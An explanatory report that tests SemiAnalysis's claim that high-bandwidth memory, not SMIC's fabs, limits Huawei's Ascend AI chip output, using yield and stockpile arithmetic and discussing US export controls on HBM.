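# Does High-Bandwidth Memory, Not Chip Factories, Limit Chinese AI Chip Output?

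## What did SemiAnalysis claim, and how can memory limit chip output?

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, China's main alternative to those of the American company Nvidia. US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips can go to China, so the number of Ascends Huawei can make in a year roughly indicates how much AI computing power China can supply for itself. Discussion of that number long centered on the factories of SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer. On 8 September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that SMIC would soon have capacity to spare, and that Huawei would instead run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in all the leading AI chips.

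### What goes into an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which holds several dies. The logic die does the computing. A factory prints many copies of it on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. The share that work is called the yield. Large dies fail more often because each one covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect. This is a problem for SMIC because the Ascend dies it makes are large and its process is less mature than its foreign rivals'.

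HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer runs vertical connections through DRAM dies, then bonds eight or twelve of the dies on top of a base die to form an HBM stack. Any of these bonds can fail. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives an example in which 99% of bonds succeed, so about 92% of eight-layer stacks have no failed bonds. It also names the tools for making the vertical connections as the main obstacle to converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM. A company that makes a lot of DRAM can therefore still make very little HBM.

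Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks by placing them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring. Each modern stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many to fit on a circuit board.

AI chips need this much bandwidth because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip rereads the model's weights and its stored record of the conversation from memory. If the memory is slow, the logic die sits idle. Reading a user's prompt requires less bandwidth because the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. A designer can therefore use slower, more plentiful memory, though the chip will suit fewer jobs. Patel and colleagues dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei seems to have taken it anyway with one of its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950PR, according to Epoch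 AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production. China's main hope for making its own HBM is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan with ties to Huawei, was still at research scale in August 2025. Huawei depends on SMIC for logic dies, but it also obtained about 2.9 million, in breach of export controls, from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

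### The scarcest part sets the total

A technical paper from Huawei, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), describes the chip's layout: two identical logic dies sharing eight memory stacks. Every 910C uses up parts in that ratio, and a spare die cannot stand in for a missing stack. Counting only parts that work, the rule is:

finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smallest of (logic dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packages the lines can assemble)

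A hypothetical company has 1,000 logic dies, 2,400 memory stacks and packaging lines that can handle 450 chips. Each chip needs two dies and eight stacks, so the company has enough dies for 500 chips but only enough stacks for 300. It assembles 300, and memory is the binding constraint. If it doubles its dies to 2,000, it still assembles 300 chips and leaves 1,400 dies unused. If it instead buys 1,600 more stacks, it has enough memory for 500 chips, but output rises only to 450 because packaging is now the binding constraint.

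Some packages fail after assembly. In its own estimate of Chinese output, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* assumes that 70% work. At that rate, the company's first 300 packages would yield 210 working ones. Each failed 910C wastes eight good memory stacks, so better packaging raises output even when memory is the scarce part.

A company with a stockpile of foreign memory can avoid a shortage until the stockpile runs out. Its chip output then drops to what current deliveries allow. SemiAnalysis forecast such a drop for Huawei.

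### The claim, in three parts

The forecast breaks into three statements, and events could bear out some of them and not others:

1. SMIC would have enough capacity for Ascend logic dies by the end of 2025.
2. The foreign HBM that China had stockpiled would run out at about that time.
3. Chinese-made HBM would then support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, unless more came in by smuggling.

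The first claim rests largely on SMIC's ability to reallocate capacity. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC gave only a small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors were better business, and that it could change that split quickly. They expected the TSMC dies to last about nine more months, by which time SMIC could take over. They estimated that Huawei could produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory.

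The conclusion about memory does not depend on that figure, which is easy to doubt. If domestic HBM were enough for only 300,000 chips, 600,000 working dies, two per chip, would use it all up. SMIC could fall far short of the forecast and memory would still limit output. But lower SMIC output would reduce the number of extra chips that more memory would allow, perhaps to one million rather than five million.

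SemiAnalysis was less consistent on the second part. It wrote in one place that memory would become the bottleneck "next year", in another that this would happen by the end of 2025, and in a third that memory was already holding 2025 output down to 805,000 Ascends of all types, when the factories could have supported more. In the third version, memory limits output before the stockpile is gone. That could be true if Huawei was rationing its stacks or could not get all of them, but SemiAnalysis does not explain it.

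The third part comes from an estimate that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 chips, the bottom of the range. The top of the range needs 2.4 million stacks, and neither figure allows for packages that fail. Elsewhere SemiAnalysis says only that Huawei could not reach one million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, which is a much higher limit.

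SemiAnalysis predicted that, "assuming no smuggling", China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. It did not believe that smuggling had stopped altogether, and it pointed to the strong incentive to continue. It also warned that CXMT could beat the estimate by stockpiling tools or raising its yields. A 2026 total above 300,000 would therefore not refute its analysis by itself, because the implications would depend on what memory the extra chips used. Smuggled or left-over Korean stacks would fit the view that memory sets the limit, but chips with no HBM at all would be harder to reconcile with it.

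Later coverage left out much of this. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* kept the phrase "without foreign HBM" but omitted smuggling and moved the one-million ceiling from 2026 to 2025. Zuhair, in *China’s AI Accelerator Industry Is ‘Nothing’ Without Access to Foreign HBM*, wrote that Huawei could easily produce 805,000 910Cs but lacked the memory for them. SemiAnalysis actually expected Huawei to produce 805,000 chips with the memory it had, and only 653,000 of those were 910Cs. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* (2025), which reprints a summary from the site TechPowerUp, makes the same mistake and doesn't mention smuggling. Some of this confusion is understandable, because one sentence in the original has output growing from 805,000 "this year" to 1,175,000 "in 2025",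 which was the same year.

### How SemiAnalysis arrived at it

Two years earlier, the firm had described nearly the opposite situation. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported that China had bought millions of units of HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung that year but made no high-volume chip that used them. They inferred that the memory was meant for a new Huawei processor. They also estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity was already nearly enough to make millions of AI chips, even if half the dies failed.

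SemiAnalysis's claim that memory had replaced SMIC as the limit on Huawei's chip output is sometimes easy to misdate to 2024, when Washington first restricted HBM sales to China. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), from that October, concentrated on factories and their equipment. The closest 2024 statement came in a podcast conversation in December, on the day the US government announced the HBM rule, published as a transcript in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024). Patel called memory and logic the two linchpins of AI chip manufacturing and said that China's HBM industry lagged behind its logic industry. Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, predicted that the new rule would constrain Chinese AI development. Neither Patel nor Wang said that memory had become the limit on Huawei's output.

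In April 2025, SemiAnalysis came closer to calling HBM the bottleneck. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article on Huawei's 384-chip computing system, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) counted 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and judged China "even more reliant" on foreigners for HBM than for logic. But they listed HBM alongside factory tools, servicing and chemicals as things whose control would decide how far SMIC's Ascend production could grow. SemiAnalysis didn't call HBM the bottleneck until its September report, which used the word in its subtitle.

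The firm's view of CXMT also changed quickly. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's capacity for the vertical connections in HBM to match Micron's by the end of the year. Less than four weeks later, they wrote that CXMT had not yet installed the tooling to convert its ordinary DRAM lines. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the 2026 forecast depends on the second.

### The firm behind the forecast

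SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip supply chain. Subscribers pay for its full reports and for data products such as its Accelerator Model, which forecasts memory demand for each chip. Other analysts rely on its numbers. Epoch AI also calls HBM the binding near-term constraint on Huawei's production, but it takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, so its conclusion is not fully independent support for SemiAnalysis's claim.

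In the September report, Patel and colleagues also argue for tighter controls. They want Washington to put CXMT on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, to extend controls to the Chinese packaging companies that could stack memory chips for it, and to have intelligence agencies hunt for smuggled memory. The firm was already calling for tighter controls in October 2024, before it had named memory as the limit. This advocacy doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and a reader who opposes the controls could accept every number, since the recommendations also assume that the benefits of slowing Chinese AI outweigh the drawbacks. But Patel and colleagues have a stake in showing both that the controls work and that they have gaps, and most of the estimates behind the forecast are their own.

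SemiAnalysis also cites evidence from outside its model. It notes that in trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. This would make sense if China were short of memory, but also if its negotiators thought memory was the concession they could get.

### The same shortage outside China

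HBM was scarce worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's HBM by value that year and a similar share of the most advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. It estimated each company's chip output, largely from financial filings, multiplied that by the amount of each component per chip, and divided the totals by estimates of world supply. Epoch AI concluded from the difference in shares that memory and packaging had limited production more than logic had.

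The percentages alone don't establish that conclusion. AI chip designers are almost the only buyers of HBM, so they would take most of it even in a glut, whereas they compete with phone and PC makers for advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides better evidence. All three big HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory replaced it during 2025. The tightest input may change again, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists TSMC's 3-nanometer logic among the biggest constraints on the industry.

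Epoch AI calls logic a "softer" constraint because an AI company could outbid a phone maker for existing wafers, while making more HBM required new capacity. SemiAnalysis applies the same reasoning to China, where SMIC could make Ascends instead of phone processors. The comparison is limited because TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic at high yield, while SMIC makes far less and has poor yields on large dies. Whether SMIC has wafers to spare therefore depends on how many it can process and how many of the dies work.

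## How many chips could the factories and the memory stockpile each support?

SemiAnalysis calls Huawei's stock of about 2.9 million TSMC logic dies the "die bank". Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives a lower figure of more than two million dies, from unnamed government officials, in its March 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

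The Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip of 2024, has one of these dies, and the 910C has two. Patel and colleagues calculated that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. This assumes that every die is used and no chips fail in packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If 910Bs failed at the same rate, the die bank would be enough for about 1.4 million working Ascends instead of 1.85 million.

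Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei's actual output was lower still, at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. They expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years' output contains just under two million dies. At a 75% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies to make these chips. The TSMC dies could have covered all of that, so we can't tell from these output figures whether SMIC was making Ascend dies in volume.

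SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for one million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But all the Ascends it expected Huawei to finish that year contain only about 1.5 million dies. If SMIC made 2.5 million, Huawei didn't need the die bank in 2025, yet SemiAnalysis says in the same article that output would have been much lower without the bank. Perhaps the 2.5 million includes TSMC dies.

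The physical evidence points to TSMC as the maker of the dies. The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart multiple 910C chips and found TSMC dies and memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, an older generation. Patel and colleagues had already written in April that TechInsights, the US government and others found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C they examined.

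A teardown can show which parts a chip contains, but not how many of those parts Huawei had. Huawei may have assembled those samples months earlier, and it had reason to use the TSMC dies first if they were better. The teardowns confirm that Huawei relied on foreign parts, but they don't support the claim that SMIC was ready to take over.

### What SMIC's wafers could yield

SemiAnalysis bases that claim on what it called a conservative estimate of SMIC's total capacity for chips of the 7-nanometer class and below. It put that capacity at 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

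CSIS estimates that a standard 300 mm wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies of 665 square millimeters each. At an assumed yield of 50%, 40 of them work. If SMIC gave Ascends 5% of its 45,000 wafers a month, or 2,250 wafers, it would make 90,000 working dies a month and about 1.1 million a year. This supports SemiAnalysis's statement that SMIC could make more than a million dies by allocating a share of capacity "as low as single digit percentages". Each 910C uses two dies, so a million dies would be enough for only 500,000 910Cs before packaging losses.

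SemiAnalysis shows its yield assumptions only in charts, so this table shows how the result changes with yield. The yields are assumptions, and the other columns follow from them at 80 dies per wafer and 45,000 wafers a month.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Dies per year from 5% of capacity | Share of capacity needed for one million dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 432,000 | 11.6% |
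| 30% | 24 | 648,000 | 7.7% |
| 40% | 32 | 864,000 | 5.8% |
| 50% | 40 | 1,080,000 | 4.6% |

Even at a 20% yield, SMIC would need only about 12% of its capacity, or 9% once it reached 60,000 wafers a month. The single-digit claim is fairly safe if the capacity estimate is right.

Patel and colleagues also wrote in the article that SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But that many wafers hold 1.6 million dies, so SMIC could not make two million even if every die worked. Patel and colleagues probably meant millions per year. At a 50% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give 9.6 million dies a year, close to what Huawei would need for the five million 910Cs that SemiAnalysis thought possible in 2026 with unlimited memory.

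3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports the claim as an annual figure. It also attributes to SemiAnalysis an inconsistent forecast that half of SMIC's capacity will produce more than five million dies in the last quarter of 2026 at a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months comes to 7.2 million dies before yield losses, so producing five million would require a yield of about 70%.

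### The evidence on yield

Published figures for SMIC's yield on Ascends range from 20% to 50%, but they may not all measure the same thing. In November 2024, Reuters reported yields of about 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). The 910C is made of two 910B dies, so the yield per die should be the same for both chips. The lower figure may count finished pairs. If half of all dies work and the factory doesn't test them before pairing them, both dies work in only a quarter of the pairs.

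The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield had risen to nearly 40%, enough to make the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Tsai and Li repeat these figures in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. CSIS's industry sources said the report was wrong and the true yield was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance, for which Huawei had few customers. In May, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho put the yield at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

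SMIC's phone processors provide a rough check on estimates of Ascend yield, because yield drops exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would. The same formula gives about 18% for an Ascend die. For half of the Ascend dies to work, about 87% of the phone dies would have to work, but CSIS estimates that only 50–70% of SMIC's phone processors do.

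This makes a 20% yield more believable than 50% for early 2025, but it isn't conclusive. The formula assumes that any defect makes a die unusable, whereas Huawei might sell some defective dies with the faulty part switched off. SMIC's yield could also improve with practice. But 50% would have been high even for TSMC, which CSIS says got about 41.5% defect-free dies when Nvidia moved its somewhat larger chips to the 7-nanometer process in 2020.

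### The evidence on capacity

Disagreement over capacity matters more. CSIS reported that SMIC was processing about 20,000 7-nanometer wafers a month in early 2025 and expected to reach 50,000 by the end of the year, which is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate. According to CSIS, SMIC had enough lithography machines to expand this fast but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. CSIS's sources said Huawei had arranged for SMIC to get such tools from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from Huawei's own plant in Dongguan. The companies had bought them legally by saying they would make only less advanced chips.

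A year later, the expansion seemed to be well behind that schedule. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, reports that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at this level in February 2026 and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap could be the difference between installed capacity and actual output, since new lines take time to fill. But if SMIC could process only 20,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield, it would need about 26% of them to make a million Ascend dies a year.

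J.P. Morgan was also more cautious than SemiAnalysis. According to 3DTested, the bank expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. It also estimated that SMIC took about six months to process a wafer, roughly twice as long as TSMC, and that packaging and assembly took two more. At that pace, a wafer started in December 2025 wouldn't become a finished 910C until August 2026, so capacity that SMIC added at the end of 2025 would add nothing to that year's output and little to output in the first half of 2026.

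Chinese factories would supply dies for 400,000 to 425,000 910Cs in 2026 on J.P. Morgan's figures, while SemiAnalysis expected Chinese memory to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000. By these estimates, memory would be the tighter limit, but unlimited memory would add at most 175,000 chips, plus whatever Huawei could make from leftover TSMC dies. On SemiAnalysis's figures, unlimited memory would add nearly five million chips. Memory is the binding constraint on both sets of figures, but the controls on memory look decisive only on SemiAnalysis's.

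Analysts also disagree about how much of SMIC's capacity Huawei could claim. SemiAnalysis argues that Huawei could cut back on phone processors without leaving China short of phones, because rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still get theirs from TSMC. It also believes that Huawei has its network switches and server processors made at TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. CSIS agrees that Huawei has more influence over SMIC than any other customer does, but points out that Huawei needs 7-nanometer chips for its phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and that SMIC has other customers. One of them, the AI chip designer Cambricon, wants to deliver about 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

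### How far 13 million stacks go

SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.6 million 910Cs from the stockpiled memory is 13 million stacks divided by the eight in each 910C. Huawei would reach that number only if it got every stack, used them all in 910Cs and lost none in packaging. With a 75% packaging yield, the same stacks would make about 1.2 million.

Huawei also used some of the memory in 910Bs. A 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI takes the stockpiled stacks to hold 16 gigabytes each, so each chip needs four. SemiAnalysis's output figures then imply the following use of stacks, if all the 2024 chips were 910Bs:

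- 2024: 507,000 910Bs × 4 = 2.0 million
- 2025: 653,000 910Cs × 8 = 5.2 million
- 2025: 152,000 910Bs × 4 = 0.6 million

The total is about 7.9 million stacks, which leaves more than five million of the 13 million unaccounted for. If the stockpile ran out by the end of 2025, as SemiAnalysis predicted, those stacks must have gone into failed packages or to other companies. This table shows how many stacks would be left at different packaging yields if Huawei got all 13 million, and if it got 80% of them, the share Epoch AI assumes.

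| Packaging yield | Stacks used | Left if Huawei got all 13 million | Left if Huawei got 10.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | 2.5 million |
| 80% | 9.8 million | 3.2 million | 0.6 million |
| 75% | 10.5 million | 2.5 million | none |
| 60% | 13.1 million | none | none |

SemiAnalysis's prediction holds if Huawei got 80% of the memory stacks and a quarter of its packages failed. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the failure rate matches what CSIS heard from industry sources. But if Huawei got nearly all the stacks, it would have entered 2026 with a substantial reserve unless about 40% of its packages failed.

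Epoch AI calculated that Huawei had some memory left. It started with the same 13 million stacks and assumed that 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It estimated that Huawei produced 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, and at an 80% packaging yield Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. That would leave 2.8 million stacks, enough to assemble another 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

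If Epoch AI had counted all the chips in SemiAnalysis's production figures for 2024 and 2025, the same method would have left enough memory for fewer than 60,000 chips. Most of the difference comes from the 910Bs. Epoch AI counts 300,000 of them against the stockpile, while SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 660,000 over both years. Leaving out the earlier 910Bs makes sense if Huawei built the stockpile in the last few months of 2024, as Epoch AI writes, because chips finished before then must have used other memory.

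The result is also sensitive to Huawei's share of the stacks. If that share were 70% instead of 80%, enough memory would remain for about 150,000 910Cs, and at 100% enough for about 540,000. Epoch AI raises its figure from 280,000 to 430,000 by assuming that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, an adjustment it calls highly speculative. Even 280,000 more 910Cs would roughly double the number that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make in 2026 from Chinese memory alone.

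The only account of Huawei's own view comes from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that, according to industry sources, Huawei had enough HBM for at least a full year of its planned production. That is consistent with a stockpile that ran out around the end of 2025 or one that lasted well into 2026. It is harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's statement that a memory shortage was already limiting output in 2025, unless Huawei had set its plans to match the memory it had.

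### If Huawei made fewer chips

These calculations depend on how many Ascends Huawei made, and SemiAnalysis's estimate is at the high end. Mizuho expected 700,000 in 2025. The Financial Times reported a plan for 400,000 (100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs), up from 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024, according to TrendForce. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes as roughly double the 2025 output. This implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's 653,000.

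The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption and double the highest public estimates, although Mizuho and SemiAnalysis had both published figures well above 400,000. Epoch AI also estimates 800,000, but this is weak confirmation. Its *Methodology* explains that it combines other analysts' estimates to get Huawei's volumes, whereas it can calculate Nvidia's from reported revenue.

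The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told Congress on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He was answering lawmakers who worried that China was catching up, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), and he warned them against "a false sense of security".

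SemiAnalysis replied that the number was "significantly off the mark", because SMIC could make more than a million dies with a small part of its capacity. If the capacity estimate is right, SMIC could have made that many, but this doesn't show that it did. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies is a better objection, because government officials had themselves told CSIS that it held more than two million, enough for 750,000 working 910Cs at a 75% packaging yield. Kessler may have meant only chips with SMIC dies. Two hundred thousand 910Cs need 400,000 dies, which SMIC could make at a 20% yield with about a tenth of the 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS reported.

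Low output would be evidence against SemiAnalysis's theory about memory. The Financial Times figures for 2024 and 2025 total 500,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs, which contain 2.8 million HBM stacks. Even if a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have used fewer than four million stacks and would still have had more than six million of its 10.4 million at the end of 2025. If Huawei made only 200,000 Ascends in 2025 with that much memory in stock, then logic dies, packaging or weak demand held it back that year.

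## How did the memory reach China, and what do US export rules cover?

Chinese companies bought most of their stockpile before the United States restricted HBM sales to China. On 6 August 2024, journalists reported that Huawei, Baidu and several startups were stockpiling Samsung HBM because they expected controls. An unnamed source cited in the Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* said that the buying began early that year and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. The buyers included satellite manufacturers and the internet company Tencent, so some of the memory may not have been meant for Huawei's Ascend chips.

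Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips, according to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. American AI companies had taken the other manufacturers' capacity, which left Samsung as the obvious supplier for China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, announced its HBM rule on 2 December 2024. Exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly. Memory takes months to make, so Samsung must have had most of those 7 million stacks finished or in production when BIS announced the rule. SemiAnalysis blames the government and the press for publicizing the controls long in advance, and AI Frontiers says there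 were nine months of signals.

The two publications divide the stockpile differently. SemiAnalysis starts with 11.4 million stacks and adds other suppliers and routes to reach 13 million. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung, with 6 million bought before the announcement and 7 million, worth over $1 billion or at least $140 a stack, bought after it. A sale that large should appear in Samsung's accounts and Korean customs data, which would be a better check than a second analyst repeating the figure.

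### Lawful buyers and Huawei

Until the rule took effect, Samsung could lawfully sell HBM to most Chinese companies. But since 2020, US rules have required a license to supply Huawei with foreign-made chips produced using American technology. SemiAnalysis alleges that Samsung's Chinese customers "funneled" their memory to Huawei. Samsung's sales to those customers could have been lawful even if their resales to Huawei were not. Samsung's legal position would depend on whether it knew, or had reason to know, where the memory was going. By August 2024, the press had named Huawei as a buyer, so the risk was publicly known.

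Samsung and SK Hynix both said in November 2026 that they comply with export rules. They were replying to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which covered recent smuggling and not the 2024 sales, so Samsung's reply is compatible with SemiAnalysis's count. SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, according to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026). If that is right, the SK Hynix memory that TechInsights found in the Ascend 910C came from old stock or through intermediaries.

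### What counts as restricted memory

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets the limit by memory bandwidth density, which is the data a stack can transfer each second divided by the area it covers. Memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter needs a license for China, so a stack covering 100 square millimeters would need one above 200 gigabytes per second. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more but smaller stacks.

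Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the rule covers "anything more advanced than HBM2E", but it also covers HBM2E, the type in the 910C. BIS states in the rule that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold", and HBM2E was in production at the time. If the rule had exempted HBM2E, Chinese companies could have kept buying it from Samsung, and Huawei would not have needed a stockpile. The actual rule fits SemiAnalysis's forecast better than the rule SemiAnalysis described.

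BIS applies the rule to Korean memory through a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. It presumes that it will refuse a license for China unless the recipient and its ultimate parent company are both headquartered outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign-owned plant in China can therefore expect approval. Sellers also need a license to ship memory to a third country if they know it is for a company headquartered in China.

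The rules make an exception for companies from the United States and allied countries that use packaging plants in China. It covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site, and no distributor may take part. If the amount of memory returned in the chips differs from the amount shipped by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy or report it to BIS. Except for some work under a temporary license, the finished product must also stay below the performance limits for AI chips, so the exception can't be used to make Ascends. It remains in the current regulations as BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*.

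### Memory already attached to a processor

The HBM limit does not apply once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, if the finished chip's main function is processing. BIS then judges the chip by its computing performance, because it reasoned that its controls on finished chips adequately covered the memory inside them. That works for powerful AI chips, which need a license themselves, but a chip with a weak processor may not need one, however good its memory is.

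SemiAnalysis alleges that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied HBM to China in non-functional chips after the rule took effect. It says it raised the matter privately in January 2025 and publicly later. It believes the shipments then stopped, because the companies' revenues returned to normal. Revenue could show that an unusual source of income had ended, but not what the companies had shipped or whether others had taken over the trade. In February 2026, AI Frontiers was still calling on BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules.

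The Information reported in November 2026 that smugglers were still getting Korean HBM into China by exploiting how export rules treat packaged memory. It spoke to smugglers and Huawei customers but said the full extent of the trade was unclear. The technology site TechRadar, quoted by Stan, objected that the report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes or seizures. The report is reasonable evidence that smuggling continues, but it doesn't show whether the smuggled memory is enough for ten thousand Ascend chips or several hundred thousand.

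China can also get advanced memory lawfully inside American chips. The Trump administration decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, which has much higher memory bandwidth than Chinese alternatives. These purchases give China more computing power without adding to Huawei's output, so a shortage of HBM for its Ascend chips does not necessarily mean China is short of AI chips.

### The machines that make HBM

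The December rule also restricts the equipment that CXMT would need to replace Korean memory. BIS added controls on machines that etch the deep holes for the vertical connections in a stack and machines that remove silicon from the back of the wafer to expose those connections. BIS also now defines advanced DRAM by the size of each memory cell or the amount of memory per unit of area, which brings HBM production under the controls on supplying advanced chip factories. The old definition used the size of the features on the die, so a company could make denser memory by stacking dies without crossing the limit.

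These controls extend to foreign-made machines that contain a chip produced with American technology. According to AI Frontiers, this covers practically every supplier outside China. But BIS exempted companies in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that have their own export-control systems, reasoning that those governments could restrict the important tools on their own. According to Patel and colleagues, those governments often match American restrictions six months late or never, and CXMT can still buy leading equipment for making the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. If so, American companies lose sales while CXMT still gets the machines.

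AI Frontiers notes that the rule also leaves out equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory dies that makes the stack thinner. This gap should matter more for future generations of HBM than for the older types that CXMT is trying to mass-produce.

### Why CXMT stayed off the Entity List

BIS added 140 companies and other organizations to the Entity List in the same package, according to its *Advanced Computing SME Rule*. CXMT was not one of them. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. As of February 2026, CXMT was only on a narrower list, which stops the US Department of War from doing business with it. According to reports in May 2025, BIS was considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, but it seems to have shelved the idea during trade talks with Beijing.

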